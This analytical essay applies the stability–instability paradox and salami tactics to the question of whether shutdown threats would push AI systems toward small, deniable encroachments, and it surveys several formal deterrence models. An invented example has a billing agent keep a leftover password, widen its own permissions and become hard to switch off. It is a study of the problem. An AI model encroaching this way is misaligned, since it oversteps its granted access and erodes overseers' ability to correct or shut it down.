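# The stability–instability paradox and salami tactics: would shutdown threats push AI systems toward small, deniable encroachments?

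## The paradox, salami tactics and the question about AI

The stability–instability paradox is a claim from nuclear deterrence theory that the safer two rivals are from all-out war, the freer they are to fight or encroach at lower levels. Strategists developed it during the Cold War because they worried about Europe. If neither superpower could start a nuclear war and survive it, the threat of one might no longer protect anything except a superpower's own survival. A rival could use the freedom to encroach through salami tactics, taking so little at a time that no single loss is worth a war.

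Both ideas concern states, but they raise a question about artificial intelligence. Suppose people threatened to shut down an AI system, and doing so would also badly hurt those who had come to depend on it. The threat might rule out open revolt but still leave the system room to gain access and influence in steps that nobody would shut it down for.

### Deterrence and threats that are hard to believe

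Deterrence means preventing an act by making the actor expect to lose more than it gains. Usually the defender, the side that wants to prevent the act, threatens to punish it afterwards, as the law does when it threatens burglars with prison. The defender can also deter by denial, which means making the act unlikely to succeed, for example by keeping valuables in a good vault.

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, distinguished deterrence from what he called "compellence". A defender deters by setting up a threat and waiting, which leaves the first move to the other side. Compelling, which is usually harder, requires the defender to move first and keep up the pressure until the other side gives way. A rival's small gains can force a defender to switch from deterring to compelling, because once the rival has taken something,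 it is too late to deter that move and the defender has to make the rival give it up.

A threat is also useless against a target that cannot hear it, understand it or control itself. Schelling's example was a new puppy that wets the floor. And a threat must give the target a way to avoid the punishment. "One more step and I shoot" deters only someone who believes that stopping will save him.

A threat must also be credible. If it is believed, it can work however much carrying it out would hurt the person who makes it. Schelling observed that pedestrians stop trucks by walking in front of them, though the pedestrian would come off far worse in a collision. He argued that the United States could have threatened general war over anything it liked, even a breach of etiquette, if it could have convinced Moscow that it would follow through. But such threats are hard to make believable. Nobody doubted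 that American troops would defend California, but Schelling had heard Frenchmen doubt that they would defend France. When the offence is minor and the punishment would ruin both sides, the offender can reasonably expect "one more chance", as Schelling's children called it.

West Berlin, a Western enclave deep inside East Germany, was an example of the problem. In July 1961 President Kennedy read a memo by Schelling on the crisis over the city. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* recounts that Schelling assumed an early threat of a full-scale nuclear assault would not be credible enough to stop a Soviet move. West Berlin mattered to the Americans, but much less than their own cities did. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* models a similar crisis, in which two states might fight over an asset by conventional means but neither would deliberately launch a nuclear first strike over it.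 Because a conventional fight can still escalate out of control, the threat of nuclear war retains some power to deter lower-level conflict.

A defender's threshold, or red line, is the point at which it has said, or others believe, that it will carry out its main threat. Most thresholds are blurred. Schelling pointed out that even a government firmly committed to a border will probably not go to war because some drunken enemy soldiers have strayed over it. Leaders sometimes blur the line on purpose. President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, announced that an attack on the island of Quemoy might or might not bring an American response, depending on whether it looked like the start of an assault on Formosa (Taiwan).

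### Snyder's claim

Glenn Snyder gave the paradox its best-known form in a 1965 essay, "The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror", in which the balance of terror is nuclear and the balance of power is conventional. Snyder wrote that the greater the stability of the nuclear balance, "the lower the stability of the overall balance at its lower levels of violence" (quoted in Kurita, *Revisiting Strategic Stability*). If neither side could disarm the other with a first strike, and both knew it, they would feel less inhibited about starting a conventional war, or even about using a few nuclear weapons. In a 2015 draft paper, *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, Kroenig and Trager credit Liddell Hart with a clear statement of the idea in 1956 and note that Snyder never used the name "stability–instability paradox".

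In this argument, a nuclear balance is "stable" when neither side has a reason to strike first, even in a crisis. Stability usually rests on mutual vulnerability, meaning that each side has enough weapons that would survive an attack to devastate the attacker's society in return. Two sides in a stable balance can still be bitterly hostile and do a good deal of fighting. Writers on strategy also use the broader term "strategic stability", which often includes the absence of an arms race and has no settled definition, but Snyder's claim needs only the narrow sense.

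Kurita explains the reasoning behind the paradox. NATO planners believed that the Soviet bloc had stronger conventional forces in Europe, so in the 1950s they relied on the threat of American nuclear retaliation to deter an invasion. As the Soviet arsenal grew, carrying out that threat became suicidal. American nuclear weapons still deterred a Soviet nuclear attack, because the United States would have little left to lose by retaliating, but they no longer clearly deterred lesser attacks. Below the nuclear level, the situation came to resemble one in which neither side had nuclear weapons, and the side with the stronger army had the advantage.

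The invasion never came, and scholars still disagree about why, or whether Moscow ever wanted one. The political scientist S. Paul Kapur, whose argument Kurita summarises, pointed out that Snyder's logic does not explain Pakistan, which has the weaker army and yet has supported insurgents against India. If nuclear escalation were out of the question, India could respond with its superior conventional forces. Pakistan's ability to do this depends on a serious danger that a large conventional war would turn nuclear, which is close to the reverse of what Snyder described. The risk of a ruinous war can therefore protect small aggression in two ways. The defender may be unwilling to carry out a ruinous threat, or it may hold back even a moderate response for fear that it would escalate.

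### Where salami tactics come from

In the Hungarian election of November 1945 the Communist Party won 17 per cent of the vote and the Smallholders' Party 56 per cent. By the middle of 1948 the Communists controlled the country. In *How we took over Hungary*, their leader, Mátyás Rákosi (1952), explained to a party training course how they had done it, using what he called "Salami Tactics". In March 1946 a bloc of left-wing parties brought more than 40,000 demonstrators onto the streets of Budapest, and under that pressure the Smallholders expelled 21 of their own deputies. More expulsions followed. Accusations of conspiracy came next, and the Smallholder prime minister, who was on holiday in Switzerland, resigned rather than return to face them.

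The slices in that sentence are people cut away from a rival party. Rákosi separately described how the Communists increased their demands step by step. They gauged likely reactions before they demanded anything, and where possible they began with modest claims so that their opponents would have no cause to unite. They first asked for government control of the banks and only later for nationalisation of the largest ones. Industry was nationalised in four or five phases over several years. *Time*, in *Hungary Salami Tactics*, quoted a version in which the phrase also covers the demands, which is the sense still used today.

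The image was older than the speech. Popik, in *Salami Tactics*, reproduces an Oxford English Dictionary entry with a June 1947 quotation reporting a Budapest saying that Rákosi had "eaten the last of the salami". It is unclear how far the tactics followed a plan. The historian Mark Mazower (1998), in *Did Salami Tactics Really Happen?*, argued that commentators imposed the pattern on Eastern Europe afterwards, and that events were muddled and opportunistic. Rákosi was lecturing party members after he had won, and he had every reason to make his success sound deliberate. He also said that without the Soviet Union's victory there would have been no People's Democracies, so small steps alone were not enough.

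Schelling moved the idea from party politics to deterrence. He wrote that a child must have invented salami tactics. In his example, a child who is told not to go in the water sits on the bank with his feet in it, which is not yet being "in" the water. Then he stands up, and no more of him is wet than before. He starts to wade about without going deeper, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

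Schelling described two things that make salami tactics work against a commitment between states. First, a small trespass can pass for a mistake. A government stops a convoy or sends an aircraft over a border, and if it meets resistance, it says the act was accidental or unauthorized. If it meets none, it carries on, and the trespass becomes a precedent. Second, there is no sharp break between a minor transgression and a major one. An intruder can start on a scale too small to provoke a reaction and increase it "by imperceptible degrees", without presenting the dramatic challenge that the defender has promised to answer. *Credible Commitments* describes how this could happen in West Berlin. After some border clashes, a Red Army division arrives to keep things calm. Then the road to the city is closed as an exercise of sovereignty, and then the East Germans offer to supply the city themselves.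 At each step, there is an argument that this is not an invasion.

Schelling thought salami tactics could fail. He thought the Soviets had used them in Cuba for a long time, apparently without realising that American patience there had a limit. He suggested that a defender that cannot draw a clear line may do almost as well with a reputation for occasionally reacting when it doesn't need to.

### A stricter definition

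People went on using the phrase loosely for decades. The political scientist Richard Maass, in *Salami Tactics*, tried to pin it down, and his definition turns on the fait accompli: a change that one side makes without the other's consent, which leaves the other to accept it or bear the cost of reversing it. Salami tactics are repeated, limited faits accomplis, each too small to provoke major retaliation. Maass identifies four features:

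- **Rivalry.** The same parties compete over time, and each counts the other's gain as its own loss. A one-off land grab outside such a contest does not qualify.
- **Fait accompli.** The challenger acts first and leaves the defender to respond. A defender that wants the old situation back now has to start the confrontation itself.
- **Limited scope.** The challenger keeps each step below what it expects to bring serious retaliation. It can misjudge this, and then the tactic fails.
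- **Possible repetition.** Further steps are in prospect, whether or not anyone has planned them. For Maass salami tactics are a policy and not an outcome, so a first slice can count even if the defender prevents a second.

Maass adds a formal model of when such a policy pays.

This definition of salami tactics is narrower than "gray zone", the term for hostile or coercive action kept below the level that would count as war. The gray zone covers almost anything unfriendly and ambiguous, and Maass doubts that such a broad category can give much guidance on policy. The two categories overlap, but a campaign of false rumours may belong only in the gray zone, because it seizes nothing that the victim could retake. Construction work on a disputed reef may be a salami tactic even when everyone can see who is doing it. Deniability helps a challenger because it makes attribution (establishing who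 caused an act and whether it was deliberate) harder, but salami tactics do not require it.

### The question about AI

In an invented but ordinary case, a company has an AI agent look after its billing software. The agent is a program that runs commands and edits files on its own to complete the tasks people give it. An engineer gives it a database password for a weekend's work. Nobody cancels the password afterwards, and the agent keeps using it because other jobs run faster that way. In the spring, an overnight job fails for lack of permission, so the agent gives its own account wider permissions and the job runs. A year later, invoices, refunds and payroll all pass through scripts that only the agent maintains. The company can still switch the agent off, but it would then be unable to bill anyone for several weeks.

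Keeping the password and widening the permissions are both encroachments, meaning gains in access, resources or influence that the defender did not authorize. The word does not imply intent, and the agent need not have had any, since human contractors keep old passwords too. Three of Maass's features fit the story fairly well: the agent made changes without consent, they were small, and there was more than one. Rivalry is doubtful, because nothing in the story shows that the agent was competing with the company for anything.

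On a larger scale, the last stage would be a catastrophic shutdown, which means switching off an AI system, or AI systems generally, with very serious harm to the people who depend on them. That harm would come from their dependence, whereas most of the harm in the nuclear case comes from the enemy's retaliation. The effect on credibility is similar. A manager who would certainly switch the agent off for emptying the company's bank account would probably not do so over an old password, and anyone could predict this.

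Graduated sanctions are penalties scaled to the size of the violation, and they include responses milder than shutdown, such as withdrawing an AI system's access, pausing it or retraining it. An agent has an incentive to commit a smaller offence rather than a larger one only if the larger one brings a heavier punishment. This incentive is called marginal deterrence. If every breach led to shutdown, an agent that had already committed a small breach would have nothing more to lose by committing a large one. But if shutdown is the only threat, and people would carry it out only in response to open revolt, everything short of revolt goes unpunished. The question is whether AI systems would then avoid revolt and gain control through small encroachments instead.

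That question assumes three things. First, the AI system wants something, at least in the minimal sense that its behaviour tends towards some result that a shutdown would prevent. Otherwise there is nothing to weigh against the threat, and the old password is only a security problem. Second, the system understands the threat. Like Schelling's puppy, it would need to connect shutdown with some acts and not others, and to behave differently as a result. Third, it knows roughly where the threshold is, since it would need to know this to stay just below it. The engineers in the example could not have said where it was.

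The remaining assumption is that people would hesitate to carry out the threat. A system would have no safe region below the threshold if people reliably switched it off at the first unauthorized step, and the threat would not deter even revolt if they would never do so. In the billing example, the hesitation also grows over time. On the Monday after the database work, the company would have lost only an afternoon by switching the agent off.

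## Models of when a defender lets small losses stand

Whether a defender responds to a small loss depends on how much it would lose by responding and how much it would save. Political scientists compare these quantities in formal models, which are small mathematical games between two states. The models show what would follow if both states weighed their losses and gains consistently, but they provide no evidence about how governments behave. Their results depend heavily on what the modeller assumes about the risks of small acts.

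### Maass's model

Richard Maass's model, in an appendix to *Salami Tactics*, has two stages. The challenger, the side that wants to change things, first decides whether to carry out a fait accompli. If it does, the defender decides whether to accept the result or retaliate. Maass thought most earlier models fit this situation poorly because they treated bargaining as a series of demands and concessions, and many gave the defender only the choice between acquiescing and going to war. In his model, retaliation can be any punishment, including economic sanctions.

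The table gives the quantities in the model, with invented values for a worked example. The letters differ slightly from Maass's.

| Letter | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| i | Influence the defender loses and the challenger gains | 2 |
| x | Further losses the defender fears if it accepts this one | 10 |
| y | Further gains the challenger expects if it succeeds | 10 |
| v | Chance that retaliation reverses the change | 0.8 |
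| r | Cost of retaliation to the defender | 100 or 3 |
| u | Punishment that retaliation inflicts on the challenger | varies |
| c | Cost of the fait accompli to the challenger | 0.5 |

The defender moves last, so its decision comes first in the reasoning. If it accepts the change, it loses i + x. If it retaliates, it pays r, and it still loses i + x whenever retaliation fails, which happens with probability 1 − v. It therefore accepts the change when

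i + x < r + (1 − v)(i + x).

Subtracting (1 − v)(i + x) from both sides leaves

r > v(i + x).

In words, the defender lets the loss stand when retaliating would cost more than the present and future losses it could expect to prevent.

In the example, retaliation is worth 0.8 × (2 + 10) = 9.6 to the defender. A defender whose only sanction would harm it by 100 therefore gives way, and would retaliate only if it feared further losses of more than 123. A defender that has suffered the same loss and fears the same further losses, but has a sanction that would harm it by only 3, retaliates, provided that sanction is just as likely to reverse the loss.

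The challenger has to guess what the defender will do. Call the chance of retaliation q. The challenger keeps its gains if the defender accepts them, and also if the defender retaliates and fails, so it keeps them with probability (1 − q) + q(1 − v), which simplifies to 1 − qv. It always pays c, and it suffers u if the defender retaliates. The fait accompli is worth attempting when

(1 − qv)(i + y) > c + qu.

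The challenger can expect no retaliation from the defender that would lose 100 by using its only sanction. In that case q is 0, and the challenger gains 12 and loses 0.5 by acting. Against the defender that loses little by using its sanction, q is 1. The challenger then keeps its gains one time in five, so they are worth 0.2 × 12 = 2.4, or 1.9 after subtracting the 0.5 it loses by acting. Certain retaliation therefore deters the challenger only if the punishment exceeds 1.9. A defender that tried to undo every gain but imposed no punishment would have to succeed about 96 per cent of the time to deter it.

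Maass then combines the two conditions into a single inequality for a challenger that expects to go unpunished, r > v(c + x − y). This inequality follows from the two conditions but is weaker than they are. In the example, the right-hand side is only 0.4, so a defender with a sanction cost of 3 satisfies the inequality even though it would retaliate. Keeping the two conditions separate is safer, and Maass's conclusions still hold.

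In these models, salami tactics appeal most when retaliating would hurt the defender and probably not reverse the change, the fait accompli is cheap, the defender expects to lose little more, and the challenger expects to gain more. A challenger can influence most of these conditions. It can fortify its position and threaten to hit back, so that retaliating would hurt the defender more. It can change the situation so thoroughly that nobody could restore the old one, so that retaliation could only punish it. It can spend less by choosing places where the defender has only marginal interests and local sympathisers will do some of the work.

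The challenger does best if it plans to take much more while the defender believes it will stop. Suppose the defender in the example feared further losses of 1 instead of 10. Retaliation would then be worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, so the defender would not use even the sanction costing 3. A challenger therefore has good reason to describe its aims as legitimate and limited. Maass's example is Hitler, who justified annexing Austria as national self-determination. Such assurances get harder to believe with each new slice, and Maass warns that frequent and brazen seizures make a state look as if it does not intend to stop.

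The weakest part of the model is probably x, the further losses that the defender fears. It is a single number that stands for everything that happens later, and the model has no account of how the defender arrives at it. Yet the value of x can determine whether retaliation is worthwhile. Suppose a defender has 150 at stake, would lose 100 by using its only sanction, and realises that it may lose the whole 150, 2 at a time. At the first slice, retaliation is worth 0.8 × 150 = 120, so the defender should act. Once 30 has gone, retaliation is worth only 0.8 × 120 = 96, which is less than the 100 it would lose, and the value keeps falling with each further slice. This defender has to use its drastic sanction early, while the provocation still looks trivial, or not at all.

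Maass also points out that every quantity in the model, including the defender's fears, is the challenger's own estimate and may be wrong.

### Powell's trade-off between power and risk

In the example, the defender would never choose to use a sanction that made it lose 100, so threatening one deters nothing. But if the challenger would also lose 100, it would hold back if it saw even a 10.5 per cent chance of the sanction. So a ruinous threat can work even when it is unlikely to be carried out, if the defender can find some way to make the odds higher than zero.

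Schelling's solution was the "threat that leaves something to chance", which means taking part in a confrontation that might get out of hand. Brinkmanship deliberately uses that shared danger, with each side raising the risk in the hope that the other will give way first. In the standard accounts, the winner is the side with more resolve, meaning the one willing to run the greater risk, and military strength matters little.

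Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, objected that this was largely an assumption, and that leaders in some real crises seemed to face a trade-off in which using more force improved their chances of winning but also raised the risk of catastrophe. Powell built this trade-off into a model of brinkmanship. The political scientist Peter Schram describes its structure in *Appendix for "Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance"* (2025). The challenger picks a level of force, which sets its chance of winning a conventional fight. The defender sees the level of force and picks how likely the fight is to turn nuclear, and more force always brings more risk.

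Powell found that the challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve. He also obtained a version of the stability–instability paradox. If the strategic balance is less stable, in the sense that risk rises more steeply with force, conflict becomes less likely at high levels of violence and more likely at low levels. Snyder treated all conflict below the nuclear level together, but in Powell's model the likelihoods of large and small conventional conflicts move in opposite directions.

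A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can happen. It leaves out the defender's choice and sets the risk by a formula. The challenger wants something worth 10 and picks a level of force p, which is also its chance of getting it, so its expected gain is 10p. A catastrophe would cost it 1,000 and happens with probability kp², where k measures how steeply risk rises with force. The challenger's expected result is

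10p − 1000kp².

The best choice is the point where a little more force adds as much expected loss as expected gain, so 10 = 2000kp, or p = 0.005/k.

| Steepness of risk, k | Best level of force, p | Chance of catastrophe | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.25% | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.0025% | 0.025 |

As risk gets steeper, the challenger does less and gains less, but it never stops, because the formula squares p. When p is very small, p² is far smaller, so some act is always minor enough to be worth the danger.

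Under the formula, slicing one large act into smaller ones also lowers the risk of catastrophe. With k at 0.01, one act at p = 0.5 carries a 0.25 per cent chance of catastrophe. Ten separate acts at p = 0.05 carry a combined chance of about 0.025 per cent, a tenth as much, for the same total gain. This assumes that the gains add up and, more doubtfully, that the defender treats each act as if the earlier ones had not happened.

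The result changes if even the smallest act carries a risk in proportion to its size. Add a second source of danger, ep, so that the expected result becomes

10p − 1000ep − 1000kp².

For very small acts the last term hardly matters, so the challenger compares 10p with 1000ep. Once e reaches 0.01, no act is worth committing, however small. At that level, an act with a 1 per cent chance of success carries at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. k affects how far the challenger goes, but not whether it acts. A defender that made large offences much more dangerous and left small ones alone would raise k and face smaller offences.

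Splitting an encroachment into small acts also gives no advantage when risk is proportional to size, because ten small acts then carry the same risk as one act ten times as large. If every act carried a fixed risk regardless of size, ten small acts would carry roughly ten times the risk of one large act. Whether a severe threat encourages small encroachments therefore depends on how risky the smallest ones are, and any assumption about that needs evidence from the particular case.

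The challenger may also have some control over the risk. *Threading the Needle* (2025) examines when a state can coerce a nuclear-armed adversary by threatening limited conventional success. One condition it proposes is that the state has a military option that can succeed without crossing the escalation thresholds it wants to observe. Such an option helps the state manage the trade-off between power and risk.

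### Two explanations under one name

Writers on the stability–instability paradox often merge its two explanations of small aggression. One is that states feel free to start a limited conflict because it is unlikely to turn nuclear. The other is that a limited conflict is dangerous enough to stop the stronger side from responding with full force.

Kapur (2005), in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, found two explanations of the stability–instability paradox in the literature on South Asia, though he did not claim that they formed two worked-out schools. Šumit Ganguly attributed the paradox's effects to fear of nuclear escalation, and Lowell Dittmer wrote that this fear makes it easier to resort to violence. Kenneth Waltz, by contrast, held that countries can fight at low levels because they cannot fight at high ones, and Scott Sagan wrote of a stable nuclear balance that lets states attack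 with impunity. Kapur objected that nobody could tell whether the paradox explained the violence in South Asia without first deciding how it was supposed to work.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "stability", which in Snyder's argument concerned the incentive to strike first. Kapur uses "strategic stability" to mean a low probability that a conventional war will become nuclear, and argues that the paradox requires this meaning. He adds that the relevant probability is the one decision-makers believe. A situation can be stable in Snyder's sense but not in Kapur's, because a war may turn nuclear by accident even when neither side has anything to gain from a first strike.

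Making escalation more likely should reduce small conflicts if they happen because escalation is unlikely, but increase them if they happen because the defender fears escalation. Kapur recounts that American policy in Cold War Europe followed the first explanation. The United States stationed troops and tactical nuclear weapons on the continent partly as a tripwire, so that a Soviet attack would automatically involve American forces and create a risk of nuclear war without a president having to choose it. Kapur also notes a limit to the second explanation. If the balance were so unstable that even a border raid might go nuclear at once, raiding would be too dangerous as well.

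Kroenig and Trager formalize the first explanation. In their model, either of two states can start a conventional war, and both then decide at the same moment whether to launch a nuclear attack. Suppose one state could destroy most of the other's arsenal by striking first. The weaker state expects the strike and would rather launch its weapons than lose them, and the stronger state knows this. Any conventional war would therefore turn nuclear, so neither starts one. If neither state has such an advantage, a war can stay conventional, and a state unhappy enough with the status quo may start one.

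Their game has another possible outcome, in which neither side challenges the status quo because each expects any challenge to bring a nuclear attack. Kroenig and Trager set it aside as unrealistic, since nuclear powers have often had low-level conflicts. Their model also assumes that nuclear war happens only if someone decides to start it. They concede that the result could reverse if nuclear war could start by chance and grew more likely as the fighting became more severe. The conventionally stronger state might then hold back, and conflict would become more attractive to the weaker one, but they think this is the exception.

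Maass's inequality helps show why the distinction matters. In the worked example, a defender whose sanction would bring it a loss of 3 retaliates, because retaliation is worth 9.6. If that sanction also had a 1 per cent chance of starting a chain of events that would bring the defender a loss of 1,000, the expected loss from using it would rise from 3 to 13, and the defender would give way. Any chance above 0.66 per cent would be enough. A milder sanction therefore solves the problem for a defender whose only difficulty is that its one sanction is too drastic to use, but it helps a defender who fears escalation only if that defender believes it will not escalate.

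### Whether a small conflict stays small

The political scientist Robert Jervis accepted the logic of the paradox but doubted it described real crises. States that feel safe fighting at low levels must believe they can keep the fighting there, and Jervis thought nobody could be sure of that. Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare*, quotes his warning that low-level adventures can lead to very heavy losses through "a chain of actions that cannot be entirely foreseen or controlled".

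Better control would not necessarily make the situation safer. Jervis compared it to Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses. If the cars had better brakes, the drivers would go faster to produce the same fear.

In the simplified version of Powell's model, Jervis's objection means that e is never zero, so even a minor clash carries some risk of catastrophe. That would weaken the case for small aggression but not remove it, because e also has to be large enough to deter the challenger. The challenger has to believe in the risk too, and one that wrongly thinks it can control the risk will go ahead anyway. Alexander George and Richard Smoke, whom Johnson cites, found that aggressors' belief that they could control the risks was an important cause of deterrence failure.

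Johnson borrows two labels from Christopher Watterson for readings of the paradox. On the "red-line" reading, which Johnson regards as dominant among scholars and policymakers, mutual fear of nuclear war limits violence. Both sides trust that limit, so they feel free to act below it, and a small conflict has a negligible chance of ending in all-out war. On the "brinkmanship" reading, a small conflict always carries some risk of all-out war, and a state may accept that risk, or even exploit it, to win concessions.

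The likely winner also differs between the readings. If the cap holds, the side with the stronger forces on the spot should usually prevail. If the danger is real, a weaker state can win by being more willing to run the risk. In Kapur's account, the danger of escalation protects an aggressor from a full response. Brinkmanship goes further, because the state uses that danger to put pressure on its opponent.

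Johnson favours the brinkmanship reading and calls the safety of the cap illusory. In support he offers two fictional scenarios, as illustrations rather than predictions, in which the United States and China use AI-enabled weapons in a crisis over Taiwan and stumble into nuclear use. The scenarios show that a small clash could conceivably lead to nuclear war, which few defenders of the red-line reading would deny, but they cannot show how likely that is.

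Perhaps neither reading fits every crisis. Nuclear crises differ in whether either side would gain by using nuclear weapons first, and in whether leaders can control escalation, and these two differences give four types:

- **Stability–instability.** Leaders have control and no reason to strike first. The risk of nuclear use is at its lowest, and conventional strength tends to decide the outcome.
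- **Staircase.** Leaders have control, but one side could gain from striking first. Any escalation is deliberate and goes step by step.
- **Brinkmanship.** Nobody gains by striking first, but events may run out of control. Resolve matters more than military strength.
- **Firestorm.** One side could gain from striking first, and leaders have poor control. This is the most dangerous type.

On this view, states should be fairly willing to enter a stability–instability crisis even over minor stakes, but should risk a firestorm only for something vital. Clear red lines, reliable command systems and good communication make escalation easier to control, which makes small conflicts safer and, by the logic of the paradox, more tempting. A government can also mistake one type of crisis for another.

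### Risk that grows with time

Powell assumed that more force always means more danger. Schram's *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* instead assumes that danger builds up for as long as the fighting lasts, because a longer war leaves more time for things to go wrong. Schram's examples include a warning system giving a false alarm, soldiers misreading a map, and one side bombing a command centre that the other also needs for its nuclear forces.

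Schram's game has three moves. The defender decides how strong to make its conventional forces. The challenger decides whether to challenge, and if it does, the defender decides whether to fight or give way. Call the defender's chance of winning a conventional fight w. Once a fight begins, it may end in a nuclear exchange, at a rate n, or in an ordinary victory for one side, at a rate α/(w(1 − w)). The product w(1 − w) is largest when the two sides are evenly matched, so even fights take longest to finish. The chance that a fight ends in a nuclear exchange is

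n / (n + α/(w(1 − w))).

One illustration in Schram's appendix sets n at 0.04 and α at 0.1. With these values, an evenly matched conflict has a 9 per cent chance of ending in a nuclear exchange, compared with about 3.5 per cent when one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning. More force can therefore reduce the risk of a nuclear exchange if it makes the conflict one-sided.

In Schram's model, a state has a reason to act quickly and with great force when a drawn-out conflict would be more dangerous. He suggests this may be part of why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian revolution of 1956 with little restraint, although the West might have intervened. He argues that Powell's model, which generally favours restraint, can explain the limited Kargil War of 1999 between India and Pakistan but not Hungary. The Hungarian case fits Schram's model, but a government that simply wanted to win quickly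 might have done the same.

Schram's model also includes both explanations of the paradox, as two conditions for deterrence. The challenger must prefer peace to a fight, and the defender must prefer a fight to giving way. The table takes its costs from the same illustration in the appendix, where the disputed asset is worth 18 to the defender, and adds an invented value of 10 for the challenger. Each figure in the table is the chance of winning that the defender's forces must provide.

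| Nuclear danger, n | To put off the challenger | To make the defender willing to fight | To deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Nuclear danger frightens the challenger, so at first the defender can manage with weaker forces. But the danger also frightens the defender, which beyond a certain point needs stronger forces to convince anyone, including itself, that it would fight.

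With no nuclear danger, a defender whose forces give it a 0.4 chance of winning would fight. The challenger would challenge it anyway, and there would be a war. With n at 0.04, the defender would not fight, so the challenger would take the asset without a war. This would look like an improvement to anyone who counted only wars, but the defender would have suffered a fait accompli that it would have resisted without the nuclear danger.

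Schram also questions Powell's assumption that a defender can set the level of nuclear risk openly and credibly. A defender would like its rival to believe that its forces are on a hair trigger, whether or not they are, so the rival has reason to suspect a bluff, whereas troops are easier to see. In Schram's main model, however, only the defender can build up its forces, and he acknowledges that some of his results may fail if the challenger can do so too. He also leaves open the possibility that a massive opening attack itself triggers a nuclear response.

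If Schram is right about time, severe danger favours quick seizures, which need not be small. A challenger that can seize everything overnight has little reason to do it in slices. Salami tactics would still make sense for a challenger that can complete only small seizures quickly, because each one might be over before the danger had time to build, even if the whole campaign took years. This would not work if the danger carried over from one seizure to the next. Schram's model covers only a single fight, so it does not settle whether the danger would carry over.

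## Models of deniable acts and uncertain blame

In the models so far, the defender sees what the challenger has done and only has to decide whether responding is worthwhile. In practice, the defender may not be sure what it has seen. When the company in the billing example discovers that its agent has unusually wide permissions, it has to work out whether anything changed recently, whether the agent or an engineer changed it, and whether the change was a mistake. Doubt about any of these can protect the agent, even from a company willing to switch off a system it knew was encroaching.

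Small violations benefit most from this doubt. As with Schelling's border incidents, they can pass for mistakes, and wrong permissions are a common one.

### A game with several suspects

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, modelled this problem for cyberattacks. Their game has several potential attackers and one defender:

1. Chance gives at most one attacker an opportunity, and that attacker decides whether to use it.
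2. The defender receives a signal, which stands for all its evidence. The signal may suggest business as usual, or it may point towards one attacker, more or less reliably.
3. The defender decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

The evidence can mislead the defender in three ways, and the paper gives a real example of each. In a false alarm, the defender perceives an attack that never happened. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be after its voter database, but the apparent attack was a test by hackers the Michigan Democratic Party had hired. In a detection failure, the defender misses a real attack. Iranian engineers blamed faulty parts and incompetence while the Stuxnet worm was wrecking their centrifuges. In a misidentification, the defender blames the wrong attacker. In 1998 the United States blamed Iraq for intrusions into military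 computers and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

The defender gains y by retaliating against a guilty attacker and y − 1 by retaliating against an innocent one, which is a loss because y is below 1. It therefore retaliates only if its confidence in a suspect's guilt exceeds 1 − y. If y is 0.25, it has to be more than 75 per cent sure. An attacker loses 1 if the defender retaliates, and it attacks when its gain exceeds

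(chance of retaliation if it attacks) − (chance of retaliation if it does not).

Punishment that would have come anyway, because of a false alarm, gives an attacker no reason to behave.

Baliga and colleagues assume that y is never negative, so a defender who knew the culprit would always be willing to retaliate. This lets them study uncertainty by itself, but it leaves out threats that would harm the defender too much to carry out. People who depend on AI agents could face both problems at once.

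### How one suspect shields another

Suppose a certain kind of evidence turns up after 80 per cent of B's attacks and 20 per cent of A's. If A and B attack equally often, a defender that sees this evidence is 80 per cent sure that B is guilty. If A starts attacking three times as often as B, the defender is only 57 per cent sure. A defender that must be 75 per cent sure to retaliate would therefore retaliate against B in the first case but not in the second, which gives B more reason to attack. B's extra attacks then make A slightly less suspect.

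Baliga and colleagues prove that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, all the others attack at least as often as before. The effect is limited because suspicion depends on how the attackers compare with each other, so if they all doubled their attacks, each would look at least as suspect as before. The defender also cannot safely blame every attack on the worst offender, because a minor attacker could then attack freely.

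When blame is uncertain, attackers have a reason to imitate whoever already looks guilty. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was already a likely suspect because it had hacked Sony Pictures.

### When better evidence backfires

Better evidence seems certain to strengthen deterrence, but Baliga and colleagues found that this depends on what improves. In their model, these changes never weaken it:

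- **Fewer false alarms.** Each alarm is then more likely to be real, so the defender is readier to act on it.
- **Detecting more attacks that are easy to attribute.** The defender catches more culprits without suspecting anyone else.
- **Detecting more attacks of every kind.** This works if the extra detections are as easy to attribute as the others.
- **Missing an attack instead of detecting it with too little confidence to retaliate.** The attacker escapes either way, but an ambiguous detection also muddies the evidence against others.

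Detecting more attacks can backfire if the new detections are hard to attribute. In an invented example, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only if it is at least 75 per cent sure who attacked. Israel attacks at 80 per cent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50 per cent. At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks. It then learns to detect these attacks, but they look like Saudi ones. Iran can no longer be sure enough who is behind apparent Saudi attacks, so it stops retaliating for them, and Saudi Arabia starts attacking at every opportunity. Because some Saudi attacks look Israeli, Iran also becomes less sure who is behind apparent Israeli attacks. In the new equilibrium, both countries attack at every opportunity and Iran never retaliates.

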